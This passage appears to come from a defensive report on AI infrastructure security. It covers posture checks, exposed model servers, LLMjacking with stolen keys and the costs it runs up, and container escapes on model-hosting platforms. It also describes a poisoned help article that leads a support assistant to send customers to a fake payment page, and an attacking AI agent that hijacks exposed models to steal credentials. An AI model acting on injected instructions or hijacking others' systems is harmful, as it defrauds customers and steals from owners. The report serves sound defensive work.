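- The storage account accepts connections from any network. The low rating comes from the edition of Microsoft's networking rules for Azure in China.
- Content filtering is off for the model.
- Diagnostic logging is off for the AI service.

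Each low rating looks reasonable on its own. The articles are already on the shop's website, the assistant mostly discusses kettles, and a log doesn't prevent anything by itself.

An attacker tricks an employee who edits the articles into giving up her password. Because the storage account accepts connections from anywhere, the attacker can log in from home and rewrite the article on returns. The assistant then starts sending customers who ask for refunds to a fake payment page that collects their card numbers. No filter screens the article or the answers, and even a filter could easily miss a politely worded instruction. When customers complain, the shop has no record of who received the fake link or when the assistant started sending it.

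The open network lets the attacker in, the missing filter makes the attack more likely to succeed, and the missing log makes the damage last longer. The shop should first restrict the storage account to the office network and the chat application, which would stop this attack at its first step. It should then turn on logging, because another attacker may find a different way in.

A tool would draw this path only if its graph recorded that the model reads from that storage account. Attack-path analysis shows what a thief could do with the employee's password, but it cannot detect that the password has been stolen, so the team still has to consider that possibility.

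### Ranking and repair

A large company gets more findings than it can fix, so the last step is to rank the findings and paths. Microsoft takes into account exposure to the internet, permissions, and how far an intruder could move from one resource to another. Wiz applies the same idea to models, ranking a misconfigured interface on an experimental model well below the same fault on a production model with access to sensitive data.

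The ranking also determines what people overlook. Microsoft warns that its attack-path page may be empty because the product now shows only external threats that an attacker could exploit. This leaves engineers with far fewer irrelevant findings to review, but the shop can learn little from an empty page about the risk from a dishonest employee who already has permission to edit the help articles.

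For each path, the tool recommends changes that would break it. Engineers often define cloud resources in text files that the platform uses to build them. In that case, they should correct the file as well, or the next deployment may restore the old setting. Microsoft's product also checks these files before anything is running, with rules for restricting access to AI endpoints and replacing keys with managed identities.

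### What one product covers

Microsoft's April 2026 list of AI rules shows what a large vendor checks in practice. It has 38 rules: 28 for Azure, four for AWS and six for Google Cloud. Microsoft rates five of them high, 26 medium and seven low.

Twenty-nine of the 38 would make sense for almost any cloud service. They deal with network access, logins, encryption, logging, updates, malware and idle machines. The other nine concern content filters, agents' instructions, tool permissions, and guardrails, which are filters around a model or agent. The division is rough, since prompt logging and the scanning of model files could arguably go in either group.

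The severity ratings are judgments too. Microsoft describes disabled content filtering as a "significant risk" but rates it low. Missing logs are rated medium in Azure Machine Learning and low in Azure AI services. A model tool without a list of permitted actions is rated medium, and missing human approval for a susceptible agent is rated high. A shop with a refund tool should not use the same ratings as a shop with only a question-and-answer page.

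The list has no rule for token quotas, which is odd because the same product treats a missing limit as a misconfiguration elsewhere. A Microsoft rule for Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on demand, became generally available in June 2026. It requires a reserved share of capacity "to prevent resource exhaustion". A similar rule for models could at least check that a limit exists, though choosing the right number is a separate problem.

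The features a customer gets also depend on the license. On July 1, 2026, Microsoft moved the discovery and checking of agents out of its cloud posture plan and into a separate product, Agent 365. The older plan still finds Foundry accounts and projects, but not the agents inside them. The change raises costs, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's products. Eight of the nine AI-specific rules concern agents, so a customer who kept only the old plan probably lost most of those rules.

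### How common the misconfigurations are

Most prevalence figures come from security vendors that scan their own customers. Wiz used anonymized configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments throughout 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026), and calls its figures lower bounds. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) summarizes a similar study, which used general data from April to October 2025 and AI data up to December (Doyle, 2026, *Tenable warns AI adoption is outpacing governance as cloud exposure risks surge*). Intruder analyzed 3,000 organizations over the 12 months to July 2026 but did not single out AI.

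In the table, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. SageMaker is AWS's service for building models, and Workbench is Google's notebook service. An MCP server provides tools or data to language models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

| Finding | Share | Counted among | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role with excessive permissions that an AWS AI service can take on | 18% | Organizations | Tenable |
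| Inactive role for SageMaker | 73% | SageMaker roles | Tenable |
| Inactive role for a Bedrock agent | 70% | Bedrock agent roles | Tenable |
| At least one notebook with an overprivileged default account | 77% | Organizations that had set up Workbench | Tenable, 2025 report |
| At least one MCP server open to the internet | 5% | Environments with an MCP server | Wiz |
| Storage that does not enforce encrypted connections | 87% | AWS accounts | Intruder |

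These samples are large but not random. Companies that pay for a posture tool may be more careful than others, or they may have bought it because their clouds were poorly configured, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The vendors also choose what counts as excessive, and alarming results help them sell their tools.

The share of companies with "at least one" badly configured notebook depends on how many notebooks each company has, as well as on how often a notebook is misconfigured. If each notebook has a 1% chance of a bad setting, a company with 150 notebooks has a 78% chance of at least one, since 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78. A company with five notebooks has the same 78% chance only if the chance for each notebook is 26%. The 77% figure for Workbench is consistent with either case, though the second is more plausible because the setting is the default. Tenable's figures for inactive roles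 avoid this problem because they count the roles themselves.

A misconfiguration also does not necessarily lead to a break-in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers a subset of incidents on Google's own platform, across all kinds of workloads. Attackers got in through a misconfiguration in 29.4% of these incidents in the first half of 2025 and 21% in the second half. Google credits automated guardrails with part of the decline. They may have helped, but entry through flaws in outside software rose to 44.5% in the same period, so the share of incidents that began with a misconfiguration would have fallen even if their number had stayed the same. Among cloud cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, only 7% began with a misconfiguration.

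Academic researchers can rarely look inside private cloud accounts, but they can scan the internet for open model servers, or plant faults in their own systems and see which tools find them. Pecka and colleagues planted 17 threats in their eight-component test system, seven of them specific to machine learning, and ran six open-source tools with default settings. The three posture tools found seven or eight of the 17, and none of the seven machine-learning threats. The researchers' own method found all 17.

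The zero makes the tools look worse than they are, because the scoring required a tool to recognize that a component held a model as well as to notice a bad setting. Prowler, one of the posture tools, got credit for finding unencrypted traffic between ordinary components but none for the unencrypted transfer of a model. The researchers also chose the threats themselves, tested a small system, and did not include commercial AI-SPM products. Their experiment measures the default coverage of common free tools, not how often companies make these mistakes.

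Two of the three posture tools flagged missing processor and memory limits on ordinary components, but none flagged an inference endpoint that lacked adequate access controls or request limits. Both weaknesses can make denial of service easier.

### What official guidance requires

Some of these checks are mandatory for public bodies. Under SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, US federal agencies must keep an inventory of each system's components and choose the most restrictive settings that still let the system do its job. The same controls apply to AI services. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now mandates baseline configuration practices for federal agencies, according to Intruder. In 2024, CISA, the NSA and allied governments also published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which recommends authentication and encrypted connections on any interface that an AI system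 exposes.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organization ETSI, covers AI in more detail. It requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, and operators to log system and user actions. Anyone who offers outsiders an interface to a model must protect it against attack, for example by limiting the rate of requests. Such a standard binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. Still, a shop that adopted it would need evidence of its request limits, and Microsoft's April rules would not provide that evidence.

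### Is AI-SPM just CSPM with a new label?

There is a good case that AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is ordinary cloud security posture management (CSPM) applied to AI services. The steps are the same, and most of Microsoft's AI rules would suit an ordinary database. Wiz's guide distinguishes AI-SPM from CSPM by risks such as exposed model weights and AI accounts with too many permissions, but posture tools have always looked for exposed files and accounts with too many permissions. Wiz also calls AI security "an extension of cloud security", and its *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) found no sign that AI had created an entirely new class of cloud risk in 2025. A customer could reasonably question whether AI-SPM needs its own name and budget.

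The importance of a setting depends on what the resource is used for. Write access to a bucket of photographs lets an intruder deface a web page, while the same access to training data lets them change a model's later behavior. A configuration checker can't rank these two risks correctly without information about which bucket feeds the model. Rules written for older services also don't cover content filters or lists of the tools a model may use, because those services had neither.

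AI security posture management (AI-SPM) uses the same machinery as cloud security posture management (CSPM), with a larger inventory, some new rules and new connections in the graph. Pecka and colleagues judged that custom rules could let existing tools find four of the seven machine-learning threats. The other three required observing traffic between components, which also helps with conventional threats. A company with a good CSPM tool and engineers who can write rules could therefore add much of the missing coverage itself. A small company without such engineers has more reason to buy ready-made rules, provided the product can find the model server the company runs.

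### What settings cannot show

A correctly configured storage bucket can still contain poisoned data. A rule can confirm that only the training pipeline may write to the bucket, but the pipeline receives customers' conversations by design, and some of them may be malicious. Pecka and colleagues' method detected that a build server had permission to write to the training data, which makes poisoning possible. Finding harmful examples would require inspecting the data itself.

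A model's settings also don't show how it behaves. Two endpoints can have the same network rules, filters and logs while one answers correctly and the other wrongly promises sixty days for returns. Some products now scan model files for malicious code, but this doesn't test the answers either. A rule can check that a content filter is on, but not how much it misses. To check the answers and the filter, the shop has to send the assistant test questions and read its responses.

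Misuse through permitted requests is even harder to detect. Suppose an employee is allowed to look up customers' orders with an internal version of the assistant, and one evening she looks up 500 addresses to sell them. Her account, the agent's permissions and the network are all configured correctly, and she is allowed to make each lookup. Microsoft points out that theft through an agent can blend in with the agent's normal activity and is harder to notice than direct access to a database. The shop could catch her only by monitoring how people use the assistant. This requires the logs, and Microsoft rates their absence as a low-severity finding.

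## Exposed model servers and stolen keys

A stranger can use the shop's language model without opening the support assistant. If the shop runs its own model server and the server requires no login, the stranger only has to find it on the internet. If the shop rents its model, the stranger needs only a copy of the chat application's secret key. Security researchers call both LLMjacking, which means using someone else's language-model service without permission. The stranger may not have to break any software, and the model responds as it would to the chat application.

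### How a private program becomes a public service

Ollama is software for running models on the user's own computer. By default, it accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so no other machine can reach it. Its local interface requires no login (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). This is reasonable on a personal computer, where anyone who can reach the interface is already using the machine.

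Suppose the shop installs Ollama on one rented machine and the chat application on another. To connect them, an engineer changes one setting so that Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the machine's network addresses. The chat application can now reach the model, but so can everyone else unless a firewall blocks them. The change has moved a trust boundary, but Ollama still gives every caller the owner's level of access, so outsiders who reach it can list, run and copy the models and load new ones onto the server.

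Docker, a program for packaging and running server software, can expose an Ollama server to other machines without any change to Ollama's own settings. The example command in Ollama's documentation publishes the server's port, the numbered channel on which it takes requests. By default, Docker makes a published port reachable from other machines and routes the traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. An engineer can therefore follow the documentation, set ufw to block the port, and still have an exposed server. A posture tool could flag the port if the machine is in its inventory.

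Many other AI programs come without a login. Intruder, writing in the security news outlet The Hacker News, reported more than 90 exposed installations of platforms, such as n8n and Flowise, on which companies build chatbots and agents. One Flowise installation revealed the whole design of a company's chatbot and a list of its stored credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but a visitor could still have used the tools connected to them. An attacker with that access doesn't need to read a database password, because the platform logs in to the database for them.

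### Is a missing login a flaw?

Ray is an open-source system that spreads AI work, such as training, over many machines. Users submit jobs, which can contain any code. The interface for submitting them required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster. In 2023 researchers reported this as a vulnerability. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disagreed, saying that Ray's purpose is to run users' code and that owners are supposed to keep their clusters inside a trusted network.

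The public catalog of vulnerabilities therefore marked the entry as disputed, and some scanning tools don't report disputed entries. In March 2024 the security company Oligo announced that attackers had been getting into exposed Ray clusters for about seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines and could read passwords and keys stored there. In November 2025 Oligo described a successor, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used Ray's own job scheduling to spread the mining software. By then Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

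In Scarfone and Mell's terms, Anyscale had grounds to call this a misconfiguration, because Ray's code did what its programmers intended. But the classification also determines who gets a warning, because a flaw usually brings a patch and an alert from the company's scanner, while owners of badly configured clusters have to discover the problem themselves. The researchers' position seems stronger in practice, because requiring a login by default would have protected owners who never read the network instructions, with little inconvenience to those who did.

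A missing login can also expose the records a model service keeps. In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and a visitor could run commands on it without a password. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported it. The database ran on ClickHouse, which companies also use for web statistics. The mistake was a conventional one, but it was serious because people tell chatbots things that rarely appear in web statistics.

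### Counting the open servers

Several groups have tried to measure how many model servers are open. The research team SentinelLABS ran a study with Censys, a company that maps the internet, and described it in *Silent Brothers*. The security company Intruder took host names from certificate logs, which are public records of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. Rapid7, another security company, read the lists of models on open servers without querying the models.

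| Study | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days of scans, published January 2026 | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 175,108 hosts, over 48% advertising tool use |
| Intruder, in The Hacker News | Published May 2026 | Ollama servers that listed a connected model | 31% of more than 5,200 answered a greeting |
| Rapid7, as reported by Cornelißen | November 10, 2026 | Open Ollama servers in one scan | 4,209 of 7,675 showed signs of outside access |

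The table's total of 175,000 open servers accumulated over most of a year, so comparing it with the figure of fewer than 8,000 does not show a decline. In the larger total, 36% of hosts appeared only once. Some were probably home computers switched on for an evening. A home connection can also change its address, so one computer may be counted several times. About 13% of the hosts, roughly 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. That group is a better guide to how many servers an attacker could rely on, though it is still not a count for a single day.

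Intruder's method found servers through certificate logs, which mostly record domain names, so it would miss a server that has only an IP address. Its test was also stricter than Rapid7's because it separated the roughly 1,600 servers that replied to a greeting from those that listed a model but didn't reply. Rapid7's method could not make this distinction.

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a web-level login. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that one Ollama flaw likely affects more than 300,000 servers. Because these totals measure different things, repeated counts by one organization are a better guide to the trend. Censys found that internet-exposed AI tools increased by more than 60% in nine months,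 according to Underhill (2026) in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. This suggests that exposure is growing, unless Censys got better at recognizing such tools during that period.

The figure for tool use is based on a label that Ollama returns, which describes what the model can do and does not show that anyone has connected a tool. SentinelLABS rates open servers with tools as the most severe risk it found, because such a server may be able to act on other systems. In the shop's case, a stranger who reached the model server could get the model to write a refund request, but no money would move, because the refund tool takes its requests from the chat application. The danger is much greater where the exposed program runs the tools itself, as Flowise does.

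### Signs of outside access

Rapid7's evidence comes from the list of models on each open Ollama server, which includes any model an outsider loads or creates. On 3,091 servers Rapid7 found names that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817 it found models loaded from a bare IP address. If a server fetches a model from an attacker's machine, the attacker learns that the server accepts commands and can make outgoing connections. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, which suggests that nobody had looked at the list for five months.

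On 55 servers, the names contained coded paths to files that hold passwords or cloud settings, resembling attempts to exploit an old Ollama flaw. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 did not establish that these servers ran a vulnerable version or that anyone had obtained the files. Rapid7 also warned that exposure statistics should exclude likely decoys, which researchers set up to attract attackers. The 54.8% is therefore the share of servers with suspicious names. The share visited by outsiders could be higher, because a visitor may leave no new model behind or may delete it afterward.

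An open server can also cost its owner money. About 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed the server in to a paid account, a stranger could use that account through the open port. Rapid7 could not see which servers were signed in and found no proven case of this abuse.

### How quickly attackers arrive

AWS runs a worldwide network of decoy servers and reported 12 months of its data in December 2026. In 2024, the median time between switching on a new decoy and the first attempt to exploit AI software on it was 19.5 hours. By 2026 it was 107 minutes, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), and the fastest contact came after 87 seconds. An engineer who opens a port for an afternoon of testing should therefore expect exploit attempts during that time.

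AWS also counted about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. These attempts were against decoys, and a single automated program can make many of them, so the increase doesn't show that nine times as many companies suffered a break-in. The shorter waiting time is more useful to the shop's engineers, because it means they can't count on having until next week to fix the setting.

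An attacker often doesn't need to exploit a flaw. In June 2026 Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an intruder who found an open Ollama server, confirmed that it responded, and used it as the language model for an attack tool. The server had no usage quota or billing, so the intruder's work was free and hard to trace. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports on an AI agent that goes further, taking over exposed models and using them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

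Attackers can also steal keys from open servers. Versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 had a flaw in the code that reads model files. A malformed file could make the server copy parts of its own memory into a new model, which the attacker could then send to another machine. The memory might contain secret keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The attacker needs no login because Ollama doesn't require one, according to The Hacker News. The flaw is far less dangerous on a server that only the chat application can reach.

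### How keys leak

When the shop rents a model, it has no model server port to leave open by mistake. Its chat application sends an API key, usually a long string of characters, with each request, and the provider answers anyone who presents that key. A thief can copy the key without the shop losing it, and can use it from any computer unless the shop has restricted it.

Developers sometimes leave keys in code that they publish on GitHub. AI coding tools also often store keys unencrypted in settings files on developers' computers. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that the makers of password-stealing programs now target those files, and that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026.

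Keys can leak through prompts. A developer who asks a model to debug a program may paste in secret keys along with the code. To test what happens to such keys, HD Moore, research chief at the security company Dragos, sent almost two million requests to AI services, many of them through intermediaries that pass requests on to whichever company hosts the model. He put decoy AWS keys and other traceable secrets in the prompts and used each secret only once, with one provider, so that if someone later tried a key, he would know where it had leaked.

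Thieves used hundreds of the keys, some within hours, according to UA.News' *Исследование выявило утечки секретов в цепочках ИИ-сервисов*, which cites an Ars Technica article. Some thieves tried to switch on rented models in the AWS accounts that the keys belonged to. Moore found signs of a compromise at three or more hosting companies. OpenRouter, an intermediary, dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its list for customers who want no record kept of their prompts, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Customers of these services could have lost a key without any mistake in their own cloud settings.

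A safe setting can become unsafe without its owner changing anything, as happened with Google's keys. A website that displays a Google map includes a key in the page, where every visitor can read it. Google had long told developers that such keys were not secret, since they mainly identify the project to bill. In February 2026 the security company Truffle Security reported that these keys could also give access to Gemini, Google's language model. If anyone in the same project switched on the Gemini service, the project's existing unrestricted keys gained access to it, and nobody warned whoever had published them. Truffle found 2,863 such keys in a public archive of web pages. Google first called this intended behavior and later accepted it as a bug.

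A posture tool that compared the map key's settings from one year to the next would have found no difference. To detect the problem, it would have had to recheck every old key whenever someone switched on a new service. The shop likewise has reason to review its map key on the day it starts using Gemini, and to limit each key to the one service that needs it.

### Checking and reselling a key

In May 2024 Sysdig's researchers described the attack that gave LLMjacking its name. The intruders broke into a system through an old flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and stole cloud credentials from it. They then ran a script that could test credentials for ten AI services (Brucato, 2024, *LLMjacking*). The script sent AWS's Bedrock a request with an invalid limit on the answer's length. If the credentials had no access, Bedrock returned a permission error. If it returned an error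 about the limit instead, the intruders knew, without generating any text, that the model was available.

Later thieves have tested stolen keys with very small genuine requests. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* describes requests that limit the model's answer to one token, which is enough to show that a key works but too little to set off an alarm based on unusual consumption.

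A company can become a victim even if it has never used a language model. Cloud providers require customers to activate some models before use, which Brucato already considered a "speed bump" for attackers. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that by September 2024 intruders were trying to activate models themselves. In 2026, Mandiant investigated several cases in which the AI services had been off until the intruders arrived. The shop therefore faced this risk from the day it opened its cloud account, long before it planned a chatbot.

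Some of the early users were not professional criminals. Sysdig read the prompts that thieves sent through accounts it was watching and found that about 95% were role-playing conversations, many of them sexual. One user was apparently a student in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft restrict their services, and wanted help with a university project about chatbots. Sysdig could read only the prompts of people who had not checked whether the account logged them, so more careful thieves may have had other purposes.

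The security company Pillar uncovered Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a business that sold stolen access to AI models. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on Pillar's decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. The session count measures traffic to the decoys, not the number of victims. The access came from open endpoints instead of stolen keys. According to The Hacker News, one part of the operation scanned the internet for these endpoints, another tested the quality of their answers, and a third sold access at a discount through a website. Customers paid by PayPal or cryptocurrency, according to Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*. Pillar traced the operation to a person or group using the name Hecker.

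Resellers sell access through stolen keys in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, covers services called LLM mixers, which collect stolen access and sell subscriptions to it. A customer sends a question to the mixer, which forwards it to the model with a stolen key and returns the answer. The customer never sees the key, and the mixer can switch to another one if the owner cancels it.

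One mixer, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legal subscription cost between $100 and $250. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's researchers think the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. Jet Night told customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked the keys.

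### What the bills measure

Sysdig's first estimate was $46,080 a day. Brucato calculated it from the limits and prices of Claude 2, a model that Bedrock then offered. An account could process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region (a group of data centers). A thousand tokens of input cost $0.008 and a thousand tokens of output $0.024, for an average of $0.016. With four regions in use all day, the sum is

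500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080.

This is a worst case, since it assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance every minute. It also assumes equal amounts of input and output. The bill would be $23,040 with input alone and $69,120 with output alone. Long conversations push the figure toward the lower end, because the application usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. Four months later Sysdig raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day, on the grounds that newer models such as Claude 3 Opus cost two to three times as much.

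Mandiant's figures come from charges in real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Mandiant as seeing charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and cumulative charges of up to $1 million at some organizations before they shut the thieves out. Mandiant describes spikes "in a matter of hours", although TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that a company can run up $100,000 in minutes. These incidents were probably more expensive than most, because the companies involved called in Mandiant.

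In the Jet Night case, someone made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs, a little under $2 a call. At Claude 2's average price, $2 would pay for 125,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The buyers were probably sending long documents or large amounts of code to expensive models, though the number of calls alone can't confirm this. To pay the same bill itself, Jet Night would have needed almost 17,000 customers at $60 each.

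It is hard to estimate a victim's losses from the number of requests alone. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a case from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report in which an intruder started with one long-lived access key that was not allowed to use the models. The intruder obtained the missing permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider slowed the account down. Many of the requests appeared to come from a reseller's customers. If the provider answered them all, they would have cost the victim $200 at a tenth of a cent each, or close to $400,000 at Jet Night's rate.

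CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from "cost harvesting", in which the attacker generates usage to harm the victim financially. Cost harvesting is another name for denial of wallet, and CrowdStrike reports observing it more often than any other harm in MITRE's ATLAS catalog. The two attacks differ in motive, so the victim cannot tell them apart from the bill alone. Either attack may also make the service unavailable to the company's own customers by using up the account's allowance.

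### Finding stolen use in the logs

When someone uses a stolen key, the provider receives a valid key and a request that the key's owner is allowed to make. It therefore treats the call as ordinary usage and charges for it, as Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* points out. Because a single request doesn't show who sent it, the shop has to know what the support assistant normally does and look for usage that doesn't fit.

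In normal use, the assistant's chat application calls one model, in one region, from a known network address, and most calls are about orders and returns. A mixer's customers might instead call six models in four regions, from other addresses, at a steady rate through the night. The shop can check several records for these differences.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
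| Account activity log (CloudTrail on AWS) | The key, address, model and region of a call, failed attempts, changes to services | The prompts and answers |
| Model invocation log | Prompts, answers and token counts | Everything, if the owner never turned it on or an intruder turned it off |
| Usage and billing data | Sudden rises in tokens or cost | Tiny test requests, and the first hours of an attack if the data arrives late |
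| An open model server's list of models | Unfamiliar models that outsiders loaded | Visitors who only used the existing models |

The account activity log gives the earliest warning. Brucato's group published a rule that detects the failed requests thieves make to test a key. The rule covers only one type of call, and attackers were using a new type within 30 days of AWS introducing it. The shop should therefore also watch for other steps that these thieves must take or often take, such as activating a model, creating an account or a key, and asking for a larger allowance. In one case that ITmedia describes, an intruder applied for more GPUs in the victim's name and got them running.

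Some thieves check whether the invocation log is on, and a popular program for sharing stolen access rejects any AWS key with logging enabled. Sysdig later saw intruders delete the logging settings instead. CloudTrail is separate and still records calls, including the deletion. An alert on this event would take little effort to set up and would rarely be a false alarm, since the shop has little reason to turn off its own log without telling anyone. The log may also deter some thieves, a benefit to weigh against the privacy risk of storing customers' conversations.

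Spending alerts are slower but catch thieves whose methods nobody has anticipated. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* notes that cloud platforms warn of unusual spending only if the customer has set up alerts, and recommends that both security and finance staff see the billing data. A rise in cost could also come from a sale that brings in many customers, or from a bug that repeats each request. Someone who can see both the bill and the activity log can usually tell which it was. If the extra calls came from the chat application's own address, the cause is probably inside the shop or among its customers.

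An owner whose open server runs only local models gets no per-token bill, and Ollama keeps no conversations to inspect. The remaining evidence of misuse is indirect: a GPU that is busy at night, connections from unknown addresses, or an unfamiliar model in the list.

Revoking the stolen key stops the calls made with it, but the intruder may have set up other ways in. Mandiant found intruders who had created extra accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. TechRadar describes another who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around rate limits, while watching the victim's billing page to track the cost of the theft. After a theft, the shop has to trace the activity log back to the first use of the stolen key and remove every account, key and permission the intruder has added since.

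## Model files and shared hardware as trust boundaries

If the shop trains its own version of the assistant's model and uploads it to a platform such as Hugging Face or Replicate, the model runs on machines shared with other customers, or tenants. Anyone can open an account, so requiring a login doesn't keep attackers out. The shop then depends on a trust boundary between itself and the other tenants.

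A model platform has to load its customers' files and run them on shared machines, and with some formats that means running whatever program the customer put inside. Tenants of an ordinary file host also share machines, but the host only stores their files and returns them, so a malicious program in a file does nothing until someone downloads and runs it.

### Model files that contain programs

Users of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit, have long saved models with pickle, Python's general format for storing data. Pickle can save almost any object in a program by writing instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call other functions. The computer that loads the file follows the instructions, so the file's author can run code on that computer. Python's documentation warns about this.

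The Safetensors format holds only the weights and a short description of their names and shapes, so loading a file just copies numbers into memory. The weights may still be poisoned, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in the program that reads it, as in the Ollama flaw that leaked a server's memory.

Hugging Face scans pickle files and marks the ones that look dangerous. When Wiz examined the platform in 2024, Hugging Face would still run a marked file on its own machines, because many developers relied on the format. The warning could help users who read it before downloading a file, but it didn't protect the platform.

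Banning pickle would not solve the problem on platforms that accept code in other forms. Replicate accepts whole containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. SAP AI Core, where companies train and run models, lets customers run their own code because training requires it. Such platforms have to assume that some of this code is hostile and isolate it from other customers' code.

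### Three platforms in 2024

All three platforms ran customers' code in containers on clusters managed by Kubernetes, a program that distributes containers over many machines. Wiz's researchers signed up or logged in as ordinary customers and tried to get out of their own containers.

At Hugging Face, the boundary between a container and its host machine failed. Researchers at Wiz uploaded an altered copy of a small public model, and their code ran when the platform loaded the model. The code could then obtain the host's credentials, which Amazon's Kubernetes service allowed by default, and use them to read secrets in the cluster. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. It recommended a setting that stops containers from requesting the host's credentials.

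Wiz found another weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting AI applications. The platform kept many customers' application packages in one internal registry, and code that ran during an application's build could read and overwrite all of them. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on mitigations and began using Wiz's posture tool.

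Replicate's containers were harder to escape, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*. But the researchers' container shared a network with another container, which had an open, unencrypted connection to a central queue of requests from many customers. The researchers used that connection to read a prompt and its output, and showed that they could change the output. They reported the fault in January 2024, and Replicate promptly mitigated it.

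Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers got around the restrictions that kept customers' containers off SAP's internal network. Several services on that network required no login. Six file stores held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer number. A server for installing software let the researchers become administrators of the whole cluster, which allowed them to read the keys that customers had given SAP for AWS, Azure and other services. A shop that had given SAP a key to its training bucket would also have been exposed in its own cloud.

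SAP fixed the first vulnerability in February 2024. Twelve days later Wiz got around the patch with two new vulnerabilities, and SAP had fixed everything by May 15. Wiz reports that neither the SAP nor the Replicate research compromised any customer data. The three cases therefore show only what an attacker could have reached.

### The software between containers and GPUs

A container needs extra software, such as the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, to use a GPU. The toolkit sets up this access while the container starts, and it runs with full privileges on the host, the machine the containers share. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore expose every customer on that machine.

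Wiz began this research to find out whether a shared GPU could leak one customer's data to another, but put that question aside after finding so many openings for attack in the toolkit. Its results therefore concern the software around the GPU and do not show whether the GPU itself leaks data.

The flaw they reported in September 2024 came from a gap in time. The toolkit checked a container's files once and used them slightly later, after a malicious container could have changed them. An attacker who controlled the container could read all the host's files and then take over the host. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, describe what this opened up on two platforms:

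- On Replicate, they found the password to the central queue on the host, which again put customers' prompts and outputs within reach. Replicate had closed the earlier route, but the queue still served many customers, so another failure of isolation led back to it.
- On DigitalOcean's Paperspace, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, with access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

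NVIDIA released a patch within four weeks, but it was incomplete. Version 1.17.4 closed the remaining gap, according to Wiz. In May 2025, the researchers reported another flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit's privileged setup step accepted settings from the customer's container, so an attacker could again take full control of the host. NVIDIA fixed this flaw in version 1.17.8. A company still on 1.17.4 was vulnerable to it only if it ran the toolkit in CDI mode. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists privilege escalation, data tampering, information disclosure and denial of service as possible effects, which are four of the six STRIDE classes.

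On a managed platform, the provider has to install these patches, but a shop that runs its own model server on a rented machine has to install them itself. In October 2024, AWS released machine images with the patched toolkit for its Kubernetes service (Wiz, 2024), but customers still had to move their machines to the new images.

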